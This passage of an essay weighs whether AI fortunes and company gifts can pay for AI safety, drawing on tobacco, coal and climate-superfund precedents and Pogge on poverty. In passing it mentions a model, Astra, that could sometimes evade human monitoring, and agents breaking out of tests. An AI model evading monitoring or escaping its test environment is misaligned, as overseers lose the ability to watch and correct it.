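| OpenAI Foundation | $130bn–$180bn | $25bn committed, amount spent unclear | Unknown; Manifund guesses $250m for 2026 |
| Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake | Undisclosed | Transferred to a nonprofit | Unknown |

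The four Anthropic rows add up to about $250 billion, more than 130 times what Manifund expects all donors to give to AI safety in 2026. Very little of it has reached a charity, and the founders' silence has left AI safety groups guessing, according to Focal News' *Anthropic's Seven Cofounders Pledge 80% of Equity* (2026). The fund may not pay for any safety research. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the fund could, for example, help workers who lose out to AI, and that safety research will stay inside the company because it has commercial value as well as public benefit.

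Even a small part of this money would change the field. If 5% of the $250 billion went to AI safety over ten years, the field would receive an average of $1.25 billion a year.

### Whether a gift can pay a debt

Suppose the owner of the dye works owes $1,800 for a filter but gives $1,800 to the village school instead. The school is better off, but the river is still dirty and he still owes the filter. If he installs the filter, he has done what he owed, even if he calls it a gift. Whether a gift from an AI fortune counts as the developer paying therefore depends first on what the money funds. A founder who gives $1 billion for malaria treatment may save many lives, but the gift does not reduce what Anthropic owes for safety.

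Whose money it is matters less than whether the payment gives the developer a reason to be careful. A gift from a founder's private fortune doesn't give Anthropic that reason, because it doesn't make the company's next dangerous model any more expensive for the company. Still, the founders can reasonably pay on Anthropic's behalf because they have so much control over it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a company they own will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. An engineer who gives away her shares is more like an ordinary donor.

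The founders' gifts also cost Anthropic's other shareholders nothing, though they gain from the same business. The Public Benefit Fund, by contrast, would make every owner pay. Someone who owned 1% of Anthropic would own about 0.95% once the fund had sold or given away its shares. Until then nobody has paid, because Anthropic still owns the fund and doesn't count the fund's shares as outstanding in its accounts.

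The harder problem is that the developer chooses how much to give and to whom, while a debtor normally can't choose how much he owes or whom to pay. Anthropic's board controls the fund. A trust with no financial stake in the company can elect most of the directors, but Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' money against the interests of people it affects, but the law doesn't set how much it must spend on them. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told Ortutay (2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*) that the real test would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

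Nobody can rely on the pledges, because they are optional. A research group can't hire ten people for five years based on a promise that a founder may withdraw. This objection no longer applies once the money has arrived, since a researcher's salary is the same whether or not the donor felt obliged to pay it.

The size of the gifts also has little to do with how much danger the company creates. A tax on the dye works rises when it releases more waste, whereas the Public Benefit Fund grows when investors think Anthropic is worth more. If the share price rose by half and stayed there, the original shares would be worth about $105 billion and the board could add about $45 billion more, whether the rise came from making Anthropic's models safer or from releasing them sooner. Larger AI companies may well create more risk, so it makes some sense for the gifts to grow with the company's value, but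 this gives Anthropic no reason to be careful.

The OpenAI Foundation's grants are more like an investor's payments than the company's own. The foundation's power over OpenAI's board may do more for safety than its grants. If the directors it appoints had moved an extra 5% of OpenAI's 2025 research and development budget into safety, that would have been about $950 million, nearly four times Manifund's guess for the foundation's AI resilience grants in 2026. That money would also have come from the developer, which has the first duty to pay.

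Gifts can count as developers paying, but only under conditions that few gifts yet meet. An independent body could decide what each developer owes and which work qualifies. If it decided that Anthropic owed $500 million a year, and the founders gave $200 million to qualifying work, Anthropic would still owe $300 million. The founders would have to give the $200 million irrevocably, and Anthropic couldn't also claim credit for it as philanthropy beyond what it owes.

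The body would need to allow some work that developers dislike. Anthropic has promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political gifts. This stops Anthropic from using the shares to buy influence, but it also means the fund can't pay for a campaign to make developers' contributions compulsory.

### OpenAI's billion dollars of credits

In September 2026 OpenAI promised $1 billion to help protect essential services from cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes the promise as subsidised access to its own cybersecurity models and products, along with training, technical support and partnerships. OpenAI's product page, *Daybreak*, calls it $1 billion in credits. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the announcement came less than two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face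 break-in, and around the launch of Astra, a more capable model that could sometimes evade human monitoring.

This gift has a purpose close to what OpenAI owes, so it passes the test that most of the Anthropic money can't yet pass. Paying in kind is also acceptable in principle, since Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for computing.

But computing power can run any defence its owner chooses, while the credits buy only OpenAI's tools. OpenAI is a little like a dye works that gives the village vouchers for its own brand of water purifier. The vouchers help, but they also bring the dye works customers, since some villagers will keep buying the purifier after the vouchers run out.

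The gift probably costs OpenAI much less than $1 billion. Suppose it gives away products with a list price of $1 billion that cost 30% of that price to provide, and the recipients would have bought $200 million worth anyway. OpenAI would lose that $200 million in sales and spend $240 million providing the other $800 million worth, for a total cost of $440 million. If the recipients later became customers and brought in $440 million of profit, OpenAI would recover the full cost.

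The hospital or power company still gets its defences, which might satisfy a purely economic version of the polluter-pays principle. The moral version depends on what OpenAI has given up. It is probably fairest to credit OpenAI with the cost of the programme minus any profit it brings, and only for the part of the danger that its own technology creates. However many hospitals it protects, the programme does nothing to make OpenAI's agents less likely to break out of a test, so OpenAI still owes that work.

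Anthropic also gives away its product. Its Claude Corps programme pays for people to work at nonprofits and offers at least 400 host organisations a $10,000 grant each and free use of Claude (Fortune, 2026). The grants would total about $4 million for 400 hosts. The programme may help the nonprofits, but it isn't a payment for AI safety.

### When safety groups live on AI shares

Suppose a group that tests AI models has a budget of $10 million, and $6 million comes from people who hold most of their wealth in Anthropic shares. If the group publishes a report that cuts the share price by 20%, and these donors give 20% less because they have less to give, the group loses $1.2 million even if none of them is angry with it.

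The transfer by Moskovitz and Tuna solves only part of this problem. They no longer gain personally if Anthropic does well, but the nonprofit that received their stake does, unless it has sold the shares. If it still holds them and uses them to pay for AI safety work, the funding for that work depends on Anthropic's success. Outsiders can't check whether this is happening while the nonprofit's name is secret.

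The record of the drug industry suggests that money can influence research without changing any individual finding. In March 2026 an argument that something similar could happen to AI safety as a whole circulated among effective altruists, whose movement tries to use evidence to do the most good. The movement had recommended AI safety as a cause, so some members went to work for AI companies, whose shares made them rich. They are now giving the money to groups that are supposed to scrutinise those companies, often on the advice of people who share their friends and views.

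Donations from Anthropic's employees could favor safety testing over campaigning without anyone planning it. A donor at Anthropic may sincerely think that tests which feed into the company's safety policy are more useful than a campaign to stop it building larger models. If most of his colleagues agree, testing groups will grow and campaign groups won't. Anthropic has thousands of employees who disagree about many things, and some may well fund its opponents, but this effect only requires enough of them to lean the same way. They may do so partly because Anthropic hires people who already accept its approach, and partly because it's hard to spend years at a company without absorbing its view of what safety means.

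This is harder to correct in AI safety than it would be in global health, because researchers can count the children who didn't die but not the catastrophes that didn't happen. Donors to AI safety therefore rely on experts to judge which work is good, and many of those experts work at AI companies or are close to people who do. On this account, a group is captured once its funding makes it less able to publish a finding that would hurt its funders, even if it has never had such a finding.

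The argument comes with predictions for the following five years. Money from Anthropic shares will supply more than 40% of the income of AI safety nonprofits. Groups that have called for binding limits on AI development will grow more slowly than the field. METR will grow more slowly than evaluators whose work suits Anthropic better, unless it raises a lot of money from governments or others outside the industry. The worry will prove wrong if sources outside the industry supply more than half of the field's income and safety groups' findings lead to binding limits on Anthropic.

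The first prediction could easily come true. If 5% of the $250 billion went to the field over ten years, it would receive $1.25 billion a year from Anthropic shares. That would be just over 40% of the total if other donors kept giving the $1.85 billion a year that Manifund expects for 2026. But a large share of the income would prove dependence rather than capture. The field already depends on one couple, since Coefficient Giving expects to supply more than half of the 2026 total, but their fortune came mainly from Facebook, so a report that hurt Anthropic would have less effect on their wealth.

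The prediction about groups that want binding limits is a better test, though these groups might also grow more slowly because their proposals are weaker or because donors sincerely disagree with them. It would help to compare donors with and without AI shares who had considered the same applications. Suppose both sets of donors fund 30% of the technical research proposals they see. Donors without AI shares also fund 30% of the proposals for binding limits, but donors with AI shares fund only 10%. That difference would be hard to explain by the quality of the proposals. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, which gives no sign yet that donors are withholding money from it.

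Other funding could reduce the influence of AI shares. Foundations with no link to the industry, such as Hewlett, MacArthur and Sloan, have begun to fund work on AI safety and governance. Governments are a less promising source than previously assumed. The planned budget for Britain's AI Security Institute falls slightly after 2025/26, and even £60 million a year is small compared with what Anthropic's shareholders could give.

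AI companies sometimes fund their own critics, too. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and wrote that good rules would mean "*more* scrutiny of companies like ours". The gift counts against the crudest version of the capture argument, that nobody paid by Anthropic would ever ask for regulation, but it fits the subtler version quite well. The group wants developers to be open about their safeguards and supports limits on chip exports, which would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. Funding a campaign to stop Anthropic from training its next model would be much stronger evidence against capture.

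Defenders of the new donors can reply that these donors know the risk best. An engineer at Anthropic may have spent months with a model that outsiders have never seen, so she can tell which monitoring methods fail in practice. She may also have joined because the technology frightened her. Such expertise is scarce. The Counterfactual estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the field choose grants, and reports that three of them at Coefficient Giving handled $140 million in one year. The OpenAI Foundation can draw on similar knowledge, since Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, joined its board in September 2026.

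The reply is strong for technical research. The engineer is probably a better judge of a new method for detecting lies than a civil servant would be, and if she backs a bad one, other researchers can find out by trying it. She may also know more than anyone about whether her employer should be allowed to continue, but her knowledge is less help there because she has millions of dollars at stake.

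It would therefore make sense for donors with AI shares to choose technical projects themselves but let somebody else decide which evaluators and campaigners to fund. They could give that part of their money irrevocably to an independent fund, which would sell the shares straight away and spread the grants over several years. A report that damaged a developer would then not affect the income of the group that published it. Safety groups could also refuse to take more than, say, a fifth of their income from the shareholders of any one developer. A small group might find that hard to afford, especially if no other donors were offering money.

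## What happened when donors funded work against tobacco and fossil fuels?

The villagers downstream of the dye works could pay for the cleanup by buying the $1,800 filter themselves, or pay for pressure on the polluter by hiring a lawyer to make the owner buy it. Suppose the lawyer costs $600 and wins half the time. Each $600 then brings an average of $900 worth of cleanup, all paid for by the owner. Crowding out the owner's spending is also less of a worry, since the lawyer's purpose is to make him spend more. But half the time the villagers lose their $600 and the river stays dirty.

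Much of what AI safety donors fund is research into making AI models safer, which is closer to paying for filters on cigarettes or smokestacks. Donors who fought smoking and coal mostly paid for pressure on those industries, and their record shows what such pressure can achieve and how hard its effects are to measure.

### Bloomberg's money against smoking

Former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg's foundation has committed more than $1.58 billion since 2005 to reducing tobacco use, including $420 million over four years announced in February 2023. In 2025 Bloomberg announced another $20 million for countries where progress had stalled. The work covers more than 110 low- and middle-income countries, according to Bloomberg Philanthropies' *Bloomberg Initiative to Reduce Tobacco Use*. The foundation supports higher cigarette taxes, advertising bans, smoke-free public places, graphic warnings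 on packets and public awareness campaigns.

Many of the grants have been small. By April 2013 the initiative had made 500 grants worth $100 million in total, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Bloomberg Initiative Marks Milestone in Global Fight Against Tobacco* (2013), or $200,000 each on average. Even the full $1.58 billion is less than the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects donors to give to AI safety in 2026 alone.

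Bloomberg Philanthropies reports that the share of people worldwide who smoke has fallen from 22.7% to 17.5% since 2007. More than 100 countries now have at least one of the policies it promotes. But smoking might have fallen without the foundation, because governments had already agreed a tobacco control treaty through the World Health Organization (WHO), and many richer countries had adopted similar policies years earlier.

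Nobody knows how much of the fall the initiative caused, but it could still be a bargain even if it caused only a little. With about 5.5 billion adults in the world, a drop of 5.2 percentage points means roughly 286 million fewer smokers. The initiative cost about $55 for each person who quit or never started if it caused a tenth of that drop, and about $550 if it caused a hundredth.

### What tobacco companies had to pay

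In the United States, tobacco companies ended up paying for some of the work against smoking. During the 1990s, states sued them to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. In November 1998, the four largest companies settled with 46 states in the Master Settlement Agreement. They promised the states about $206 billion over 25 years and accepted limits on their advertising. They also had to fund a new foundation, now called the Truth Initiative. That funding included about $1.45 billion over five years for public education.

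The foundation launched a national advertising campaign called "truth" in February 2000. Its advertisements told teenagers how cigarette companies had tried to manipulate them. The settlement required the companies to pay for the foundation's work but barred the foundation from vilifying them, and the cigarette maker Lorillard took the foundation to court over this clause. Delaware's Supreme Court sided with the foundation in 2006.

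CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department guide to programmes that prevent crime and related problems, summarises two evaluations of the campaign. Researchers couldn't randomly assign teenagers to see the advertisements, so they compared places where the advertisements had run more and less often. Among school students, smoking fell by 7.3 percentage points between 1999 and 2002, to 18%. The researchers estimated that it would have fallen by only 5.7 points without the campaign. On that estimate, the campaign caused about 22% of the fall and left the country with some 300,000 fewer young smokers.

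The other evaluation followed 8,904 young people aged 12 to 17, who were interviewed yearly from 1997 to 2004. It compared 210 media markets, the areas in which television stations sell advertising, and estimated that the campaign had kept about 450,000 adolescents from trying smoking by 2004. Even if the foundation had spent the whole $1.45 billion by then, it would have spent about $3,200 for each of those adolescents.

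The companies raised cigarette prices sharply after the settlement, but prices rose across the whole country at once, so the increase can't easily explain why smoking fell faster where the advertisements ran more. Other differences between the places could explain part of the result. For example, shops might also have been stricter in cities with more advertisements. The researchers adjusted for such differences as well as they could, and the two studies used different data, so the campaign probably reduced smoking, though perhaps by less than they estimated.

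The tobacco company Philip Morris ran its own campaign in the same period, with the slogan "Think. Don't Smoke." *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (2009) compared teenagers who remembered each campaign. Those at high risk of smoking who remembered "truth" best had 29% higher odds of believing that cigarette companies try to get young people to start. Remembering the Philip Morris campaign had almost no effect on attitudes and was associated with a stronger intention to smoke soon. The study found no sign that the company's campaign worked, but it doesn't prove that the campaign backfired, because teenagers who were already curious about cigarettes may have paid more attention to the advertisements.

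Making tobacco companies pay did not secure lasting funding. Their largest payments to the foundation ended after 2003, because later ones depended on the companies keeping nearly all of the cigarette market. Florida had settled separately in 1997 and started its own "truth" campaign with a budget of $78 million. Its legislature cut the budget to $38.7 million, then to $7.1 million, and in 2003 to $1 million, according to *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use*. Most other states spent their settlement money largely on things unrelated to smoking. Legislators could also divert money from a levy on AI developers if they were free to spend it on other things, such as roads.

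### What tobacco companies chose to pay

Tobacco companies paid for research long before any court was involved. In January 1954, after scientists had linked smoking to lung cancer, the companies ran newspaper advertisements across the country promising to investigate. They set up a research committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, which spent more than $300 million over about four decades.

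Much of that money went to respected scientists doing sound work, often on questions, such as the genetics of cancer, that had little to do with whether smoking caused the disease. The companies cited the research as a sign that the question was still open. Their lawyers also picked some projects because they would be useful in court. The 1998 settlement closed the council. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had used it as part of a long fraud on the public.

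Drug companies tend to get favourable results from the trials they sponsor. Tobacco companies gained even without favourable results, as long as people thought scientists were still investigating whether smoking was harmful. An AI developer could benefit in the same way from honest alignment research by citing it as a reason for lawmakers to wait.

Health bodies had learned to be suspicious by the time Philip Morris International tried something similar in 2017. The *BMJ* and several related medical journals had stopped publishing research funded by the tobacco industry in 2013. The company promised about $80 million a year for 12 years to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which said it was independent and wanted to help smokers quit or switch to less harmful products.

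WHO announced within weeks that it would not work with the foundation and that governments shouldn't either. In early 2018 the deans of 17 North American schools of public health also refused its money. The company was still selling cigarettes and resisting measures that would have cut its sales, so a large gift to research looked like a way to buy respectability. Refusing the money had a downside, because the work might have helped some smokers. In 2023 the company made a last payment and ended the arrangement, and the foundation then changed its name.

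| Money | Who controlled it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Council for Tobacco Research | The companies, with scientific advisers | Helped the companies keep doubt alive |
| "Think. Don't Smoke" | Philip Morris | No sign of benefit |
| "truth" campaign | A foundation that the companies had to fund | Probably reduced youth smoking |
| Foundation for a Smoke-Free World | Its own board, but with one tobacco company as funder | WHO and many researchers refused to take part |
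| Bloomberg's initiative | A donor with no tobacco business | Many countries adopted its policies, but its own effect is uncertain |

The "truth" campaign shows that money from companies that cause harm can pay for good work. The tobacco companies had to pay, and people they didn't employ decided how to spend the money, much as in a compulsory pool for AI evaluators.

### Donors and the climate

Climate donors give much more than AI safety donors. Foundations and individuals gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion in 2024 to reduce greenhouse gas emissions, according to ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026). That was about 2.1% of philanthropic giving worldwide, the first time the share had passed 2%. It was also 23 to 36 times the roughly $510 million that the main donors gave to AI safety in 2025.

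Some of this money pays for cleaner practices, such as sustainable farming, and some pays for campaigns. Menon and Dooley (2026) report in *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* that clean electricity received the most of any sector, at $840 million, and that more than 70% of the foundation money meant for a single country or region went to the United States and Europe. A donor who cares most about the global poor might regret both the size of climate giving and where it goes.

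The best-known example of climate donors funding pressure on industry is Beyond Coal, a campaign by the Sierra Club, an American environmental group. Bloomberg's foundation gave it $50 million in 2011 and another $30 million in 2015. The campaign's lawyers challenged permits for coal plants, its experts told state regulators that keeping old plants open would cost customers more than replacing them, and local volunteers attended the hearings. By the campaign's count, well over 300 of about 530 American coal plants have closed or promised to close since 2010.

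That count doesn't show how many closures the campaign caused, because coal was losing business to cheap natural gas at the same time. The economists Coglianese, Gerarden and Stock attributed 92% of the fall in American coal production between 2008 and 2016 to gas becoming cheaper relative to coal, and 6% to environmental regulations. Those figures measure production, not closures, and a campaign may help persuade owners to shut a plant when gas is cheap. But Beyond Coal is very unlikely to have caused most of the 300 closures.

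The campaign might have been worth funding even if it caused only a few of the closures. If it caused just 10, Bloomberg's first two gifts come to $8 million per closure. Other donors paid too, so the true cost was higher, and most of these closures would probably have come a few years later anyway. Measuring the effect properly would mean comparing plants the campaign targeted with similar ones it didn't. Even then, the campaign would seem more effective than it was, because campaigners naturally pick plants that already look weak.

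### Sending oil companies the bill

In 2024, Vermont and New York became the first states to pass climate superfund laws, which try to make fossil fuel companies pay directly for the cleanup. Georgetown Law's *The Pending Fate of Climate Superfund Statutes* explains that these laws apply the polluter-pays principle on the model of the federal Superfund. Both cover companies responsible for more than a billion tonnes of greenhouse gases, without requiring proof of fault.

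New York set the total at $75 billion over 25 years, or $3 billion a year, for projects such as flood defences and better drainage. Each company would owe a share proportional to its worldwide emissions between 2000 and 2024. For example, if the listed companies were together responsible for 300 billion tonnes, one responsible for 6 billion would owe 2%, or $1.5 billion.

Federal courts blocked New York's climate Superfund law before the state had sent any bills. Twenty-two states had sued, along with coal, oil and business associations. On August 31, 2026, Chief Judge Brenda Sannes of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York ruled in their favour in *West Virginia v. James*. On September 23, in a separate case brought by the federal government, a second federal judge permanently barred New York from enforcing the law. The state is appealing against both decisions, according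 to *New York appeals climate Superfund rulings* (2026).

New York argued that it was only raising money to repair harm within its borders, not regulating pollution elsewhere. Sannes rejected that distinction because making companies pay compensation can also govern how they behave, according to Gravel2Gavel's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York’s Climate Superfund Act* (2026), a law firm's account of the ruling. A company that has to pay for emissions around the world has a reason to change what it does around the world, at least if it expects to be charged again. Sannes held that federal law barred New York from using such charges to influence emissions in other states, and that charging foreign producers would intrude on foreign policy.

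Vermont's law faces suits from the US Chamber of Commerce and the federal government. WTOP's *Vermont defends its landmark climate superfund law against Trump administration lawsuit* (2026) reported that Judge Mary Kay Lanthier heard arguments in March 2026 and promised to rule as soon as possible. She had not ruled by early September, and the law still stood. By then, lawmakers in 11 other states had introduced similar bills. All had failed except New Jersey's, which had stalled.

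On October 5, 2026, the US Supreme Court heard a case in which Boulder, Colorado, and its surrounding county want oil companies to pay for climate damage. Kusnetz's *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (2026) reports that the ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar claims survive. Law360's *Justices Fret Any Climate Tort Ruling Will Open Pandora's Box* reported that the justices worried about almost limitless litigation, but also struggled to say how the climate suits differed from those over tobacco and opioids. A decision may not come until spring 2027. A law professor told Winters (2026), in *States want to make Big Oil pay for climate harm*, that in the worst case for the states, it could end every attempt of this kind.

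A state that set up an AI superfund would probably face similar suits. It might do better in court, because Sannes relied heavily on the Clean Air Act and on long-standing federal law about pollution that crosses state lines. There is no comparable federal law on AI, although Congress could pass one that overrides state laws.

How a state calculates what companies owe could matter too. In August 2026 a federal judge upheld an Oregon law that makes companies help pay for recycling packaging, Gravel2Gavel also reported. The legal questions were different, but the contrast suggests that an AI law would be safer in court if it charged developers for what they sell in the state rather than for everything they do worldwide.

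### Where AI is different

Tobacco companies paid in 1998 for harm that had already happened. The states could bring hospital bills to court, and doctors had been counting deaths from smoking for decades. Even so, the settlement came 44 years after the companies first promised research. AI has produced some victims, such as Hugging Face, but most of what AI safety donors worry about hasn't happened. If it takes a catastrophe to make developers pay, the money will come too late for its most important purpose, which is preventing that catastrophe.

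This makes pressure on AI companies harder to apply and to evaluate. Researchers could test the "truth" campaign within a few years because they could count teenagers who smoked. If a campaign for AI safety laws cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%, nothing visible will change in most years. The campaign would have to aim for things that people can see, such as companies switching on their monitors or reporting break-ins.

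The history of tobacco also shows that pressure depends on research. Some of the early evidence against cigarettes came from the American Cancer Society, a charity, which followed nearly 188,000 men in the 1950s and found that smokers died sooner. Campaigners and lawyers relied on studies like this for decades. Independent evaluations of AI models could be used in the same way, which gives donors another reason to fund them.

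Developers also do much of the relevant safety research. WHO could refuse all contact with the tobacco industry and lose little, because nobody needed Philip Morris's help to learn that smoking kills or to raise tobacco taxes. AI safety researchers often need a developer's help, since they can't study an unreleased model without it. Refusing all developer money and cooperation would therefore harm AI safety much more than refusing the tobacco industry's harmed public health. Refusing both still makes sense for the groups that judge the companies or campaign for limits on them.

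Cigarettes give smokers some pleasure, but most smokers say they would like to quit, and a world without cigarettes would lose very little. AI, by contrast, already helps doctors and scientists. A tobacco tax might aim to cut smoking by a third, but a tax that cut all AI use by that much would also cut the good uses. Pressure on AI companies should therefore target dangerous practices, such as testing hacking agents without monitoring them.

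Fossil fuels are a closer comparison in this respect, since they heated homes and powered hospitals while warming the planet. Beyond Coal could ask utilities to close coal plants because gas, wind and solar could supply the same electricity. AI donors can't yet point to a cheap substitute that does the same work with much less risk. If alignment research produced one, campaigners could far more easily demand that developers use it, which is perhaps the best argument for continuing to fund both the research and the campaigns.

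### Lobbying over AI

Donors who pay for pressure on AI developers will face much richer opponents. According to a comparison that circulates among AI safety donors, the industry spent more than $100 million lobbying the US federal government in 2025, over 300 times the $310,000 spent by the largest AI safety lobbying group.

The gap is real, but the ratio is misleading. American lobbyists must report how much they receive or spend and which subjects they worked on, but not how much went on each subject. If a technology company lobbies on AI, taxes and privacy, a count of "AI lobbying" can include the whole amount. The ratio also compares an entire industry with a single group.

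Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted $36 million of federal lobbying by eight of the largest technology, AI and social media companies in the first half of 2025. At that rate, the average company would spend $9 million in a year, about 29 times as much as the safety group. This figure covers every subject the companies lobbied on, so the gap on AI alone is probably smaller.

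Lobbying reports also don't cover election spending, where the industry has put much larger sums. Leading the Future, a political group backed by AI investors and executives, has more than $120 million, and Meta planned to spend $65 million in 2026 to help elect state politicians who favour AI. The reports also leave out most public campaigning and work in other countries by groups that put pressure on developers. One such group, ControlAI, has briefed more than 250 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. Some of the money for this kind of work already comes from a developer. Anthropic's $20 million for Public First Action is larger than many donors' gifts.

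Tax law gives American donors a reason to fund research rather than lobbying. They can deduct gifts to charities, which may do only a limited amount of lobbying, but not gifts to groups that mainly lobby. Suppose a donor with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to a research charity. She can't deduct the first $25,000 under a rule that took effect in 2026, but deducting the rest at 35% saves her about $341,000 in tax, so the gift costs her about $659,000. If she gave that $659,000 to a lobbying group instead, each dollar would have to do about 1.5 times as much good to match the research gift.

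A donation to lobbying could easily make a difference if few others are paying for it. Many foundations avoid lobbying groups because of the extra legal rules or the risk to their reputation, which leaves more for individual donors to do. But a small budget doesn't prove that the next dollar will work well. Lobbyists do much of their work in private, so a donor often can't tell whether a group changed a senator's mind or just met a senator who already agreed.

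Lobbying groups also need something to ask for. Campaigners against smoking could ask for a tax or an advertising ban that other countries had already tried. A group could persuade a legislature to make every AI developer test whether its models would escape human control, but the law would do little until somebody developed a test that works.

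## Is global poverty also a harm that others impose?

The critic treats AI risk as a wrong that developers should stop, and poverty as a misfortune that donors relieve out of kindness. But if other people are helping to keep the poor poor, a donor who buys bed nets is also paying for something that those people should pay for.

The philosopher Thomas Pogge argues in *Eradicating Systemic Poverty* that global poverty is a harm that others impose. He imagines discovering desperately poor people on Venus. Anyone on Earth who could cheaply help them and didn't would fail in a positive duty, but nobody on Earth would have made them poor. Pogge thinks poverty on Earth is different because rich countries write most of the rules of the world economy and impose them on everyone else. If those rules foreseeably keep people in severe poverty, and other workable rules wouldn't, then rich countries are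 breaching the negative duty not to harm.

### Rules that may keep people poor

Some of the rules concern trade. Pogge, in *Severe Poverty as a Human Rights Violation*, quotes a 1999 report that rich countries' tariffs on manufactured goods were on average four times as high for poor countries as for other rich countries. The United Nations' trade body estimated that poor countries could export $700 billion more a year by 2005 if rich countries opened their markets further. Other rules concern patents. The inventor of a new drug gets a 20-year monopoly and earns the most by treating the rich. Of the nearly 1,400 new drugs approved in the last quarter of the twentieth century, just 13 treated tropical diseases.

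Poor countries' governments accepted many of these rules when they joined the World Trade Organization. But Nigeria joined in 1995 under a military dictator, Sani Abacha, whose signature hardly counts as his people's consent. Countries that stayed out would also have lost even more trade. Pogge compares a country facing this choice to a drowning man who hands over everything he owns to a rescuer who caused the boating accident.

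Two further rules are less familiar. Pogge calls the first the resource privilege, and it works like this:

1. A general overthrows an elected government.
2. Other countries treat him as the lawful ruler because he controls the territory.
3. He sells the country's oil, and courts everywhere recognise the buyer as its owner.
4. He spends the money on soldiers and weapons, which keep him in power without public support.
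5. Other officers see how much a coup can earn, and foreign companies see whom to bribe.

Someone who buys goods from a gang that has seized a warehouse gets no such protection and doesn't own the goods. When Pogge was writing in the mid-2000s, Nigeria exported about 2 million barrels of oil a day, worth $50 million to $100 million, and military rulers had governed it for 28 of the previous 36 years. Pogge thinks that even a well-meaning elected president couldn't spend all the oil money on the public, because officers who lost their cut could seize power and get it back.

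The second rule, the borrowing privilege, lets the general borrow in the country's name. Suppose he borrows $5 billion at 6% and spends it on his army. When voters replace him, the new government owes $300 million a year in interest. If it refuses to pay, foreign banks will stop lending to it. Dictators can therefore borrow far more cheaply than they could in their own names, and the democrats who follow them have less to spend on schools and clinics.

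### The Global Resources Dividend

Pogge proposes a Global Resources Dividend as a remedy. Each country would keep control of its natural resources but pay a fund for the world's poor a small part of the value of any it used or sold. Oil producers would recover most of the cost through higher prices, so drivers would pay much of it. The charge could also cover pollution, which would make it partly a polluter-pays tax like the one on the dye works.

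Pogge suggests starting with about 1% of world income. In 2005 that was $450 billion, more than four times what rich countries gave in official aid. He estimated that people living on less than $2 a day fell short of that line by about $330 billion in total. A charge of $2 a barrel on crude oil would add about five cents to a gallon of petrol. The world was producing roughly 30 billion barrels a year, so a charge on oil alone would have raised about $60 billion a year.

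Governments that reduced poverty would receive more money from the fund. If a ruler preferred to keep people poor, the fund could pay those people directly or work through charities, and if that failed, it would spend the money in another country. A determined dictator could probably still intercept some of it. Pogge also needs the proposal for his argument, because rich countries can't be blamed for failing to adopt better rules unless better rules are possible.

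### Do the rules really harm the poor?

In *Do We Owe the Global Poor Assistance or Rectification?*, Risse argues that the global order has helped the poor enormously. The share of people living on the equivalent of less than a dollar a day fell from about 75% in 1820 to slightly more than 20% by the early 2000s, and life expectancy in developing countries rose from 44 to 64 between 1950 and 1999. Nobody can say how Africa would have developed if Europeans had never invaded it, so Risse thinks the past is the only usable comparison. He also doubts that the resource privilege makes much difference, since people seized power and oppressed others long before anyone rewarded them with international recognition.

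Pogge, in *Baselines for Determining Harm*, replies with the example of an American in 1845 who defends slavery by saying that slaves now eat better and are beaten less often. Even if that were true, it wouldn't justify slavery to a slave. Pogge thinks the right comparison is with minimally just rules, which would fulfil everyone's human rights as far as reasonably possible. By that standard, progress doesn't excuse the poverty that remains. Child deaths have roughly halved since he wrote, but he would give the same reply.

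The reply shows that improvement can't excuse a harm, but Pogge still has to show that rich countries are doing the harm. The slaveholder's part in a slave's condition is clear, but Risse disputes the part rich countries play in a farmer's poverty.

In *Should We Stop Thinking about Poverty in Terms of Helping the Poor?*, Patten argues that Pogge's standard faces a dilemma. Suppose 18 million people a year die from causes related to poverty. If "just rules" means fair ones, such as equal tariffs for everyone, they would save some of these people. But Patten doesn't believe they could save 16 million, because many governments would still neglect their poorest citizens. If "just rules" instead means whichever rules would leave nobody avoidably poor, then rich countries are harming nearly all the poor, but only because Pogge has relabelled a failure to help as a harm.

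Patten imagines two countries, Rich and Poor, that trade on equal terms. Some people in Poor are destitute. They would escape poverty if either Rich kept its markets open while letting Poor protect its industries, or Poor's wealthy citizens accepted some reforms at home. It seems unfair to accuse Rich of harming them when their wealthy fellow citizens aren't doing their part.

In *philosophy, social science, global poverty*, Joshua Cohen also thinks the evidence doesn't support Pogge's boldest claim, that minor changes to global rules could end most poverty. Pogge's own figures give some reason for doubt. Between 1975 and 2003, income per person fell by 0.5% a year in Nigeria but rose by 4.1% a year in Indonesia, although both had oil and long periods under military strongmen. In *Respuesta a Joshua Cohen*, Pogge asks what standard of proof such a claim should have to meet and defends particular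 reforms, including a Health Impact Fund that would reward drug companies for how much their medicines improved people's health.

Pogge accepts that bad governments also cause poverty. He compares the situation to two tribes that each release a pollutant into a river. Each pollutant does little harm by itself, but together they form a poison that kills people downstream. Neither tribe can excuse itself by saying that the other could have stopped. Similarly, a death from poverty may depend on both a corrupt ruler and the foreign rules that keep him in office.

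That seems right, though nobody knows how many deaths depend on both. A modest version of Pogge's claim is easier to defend. If fair rules would prevent even 3 million of the 18 million deaths, rich countries would be wrongly imposing a great deal of suffering, although most poverty would have other causes.

### Doing, enabling and allowing harm

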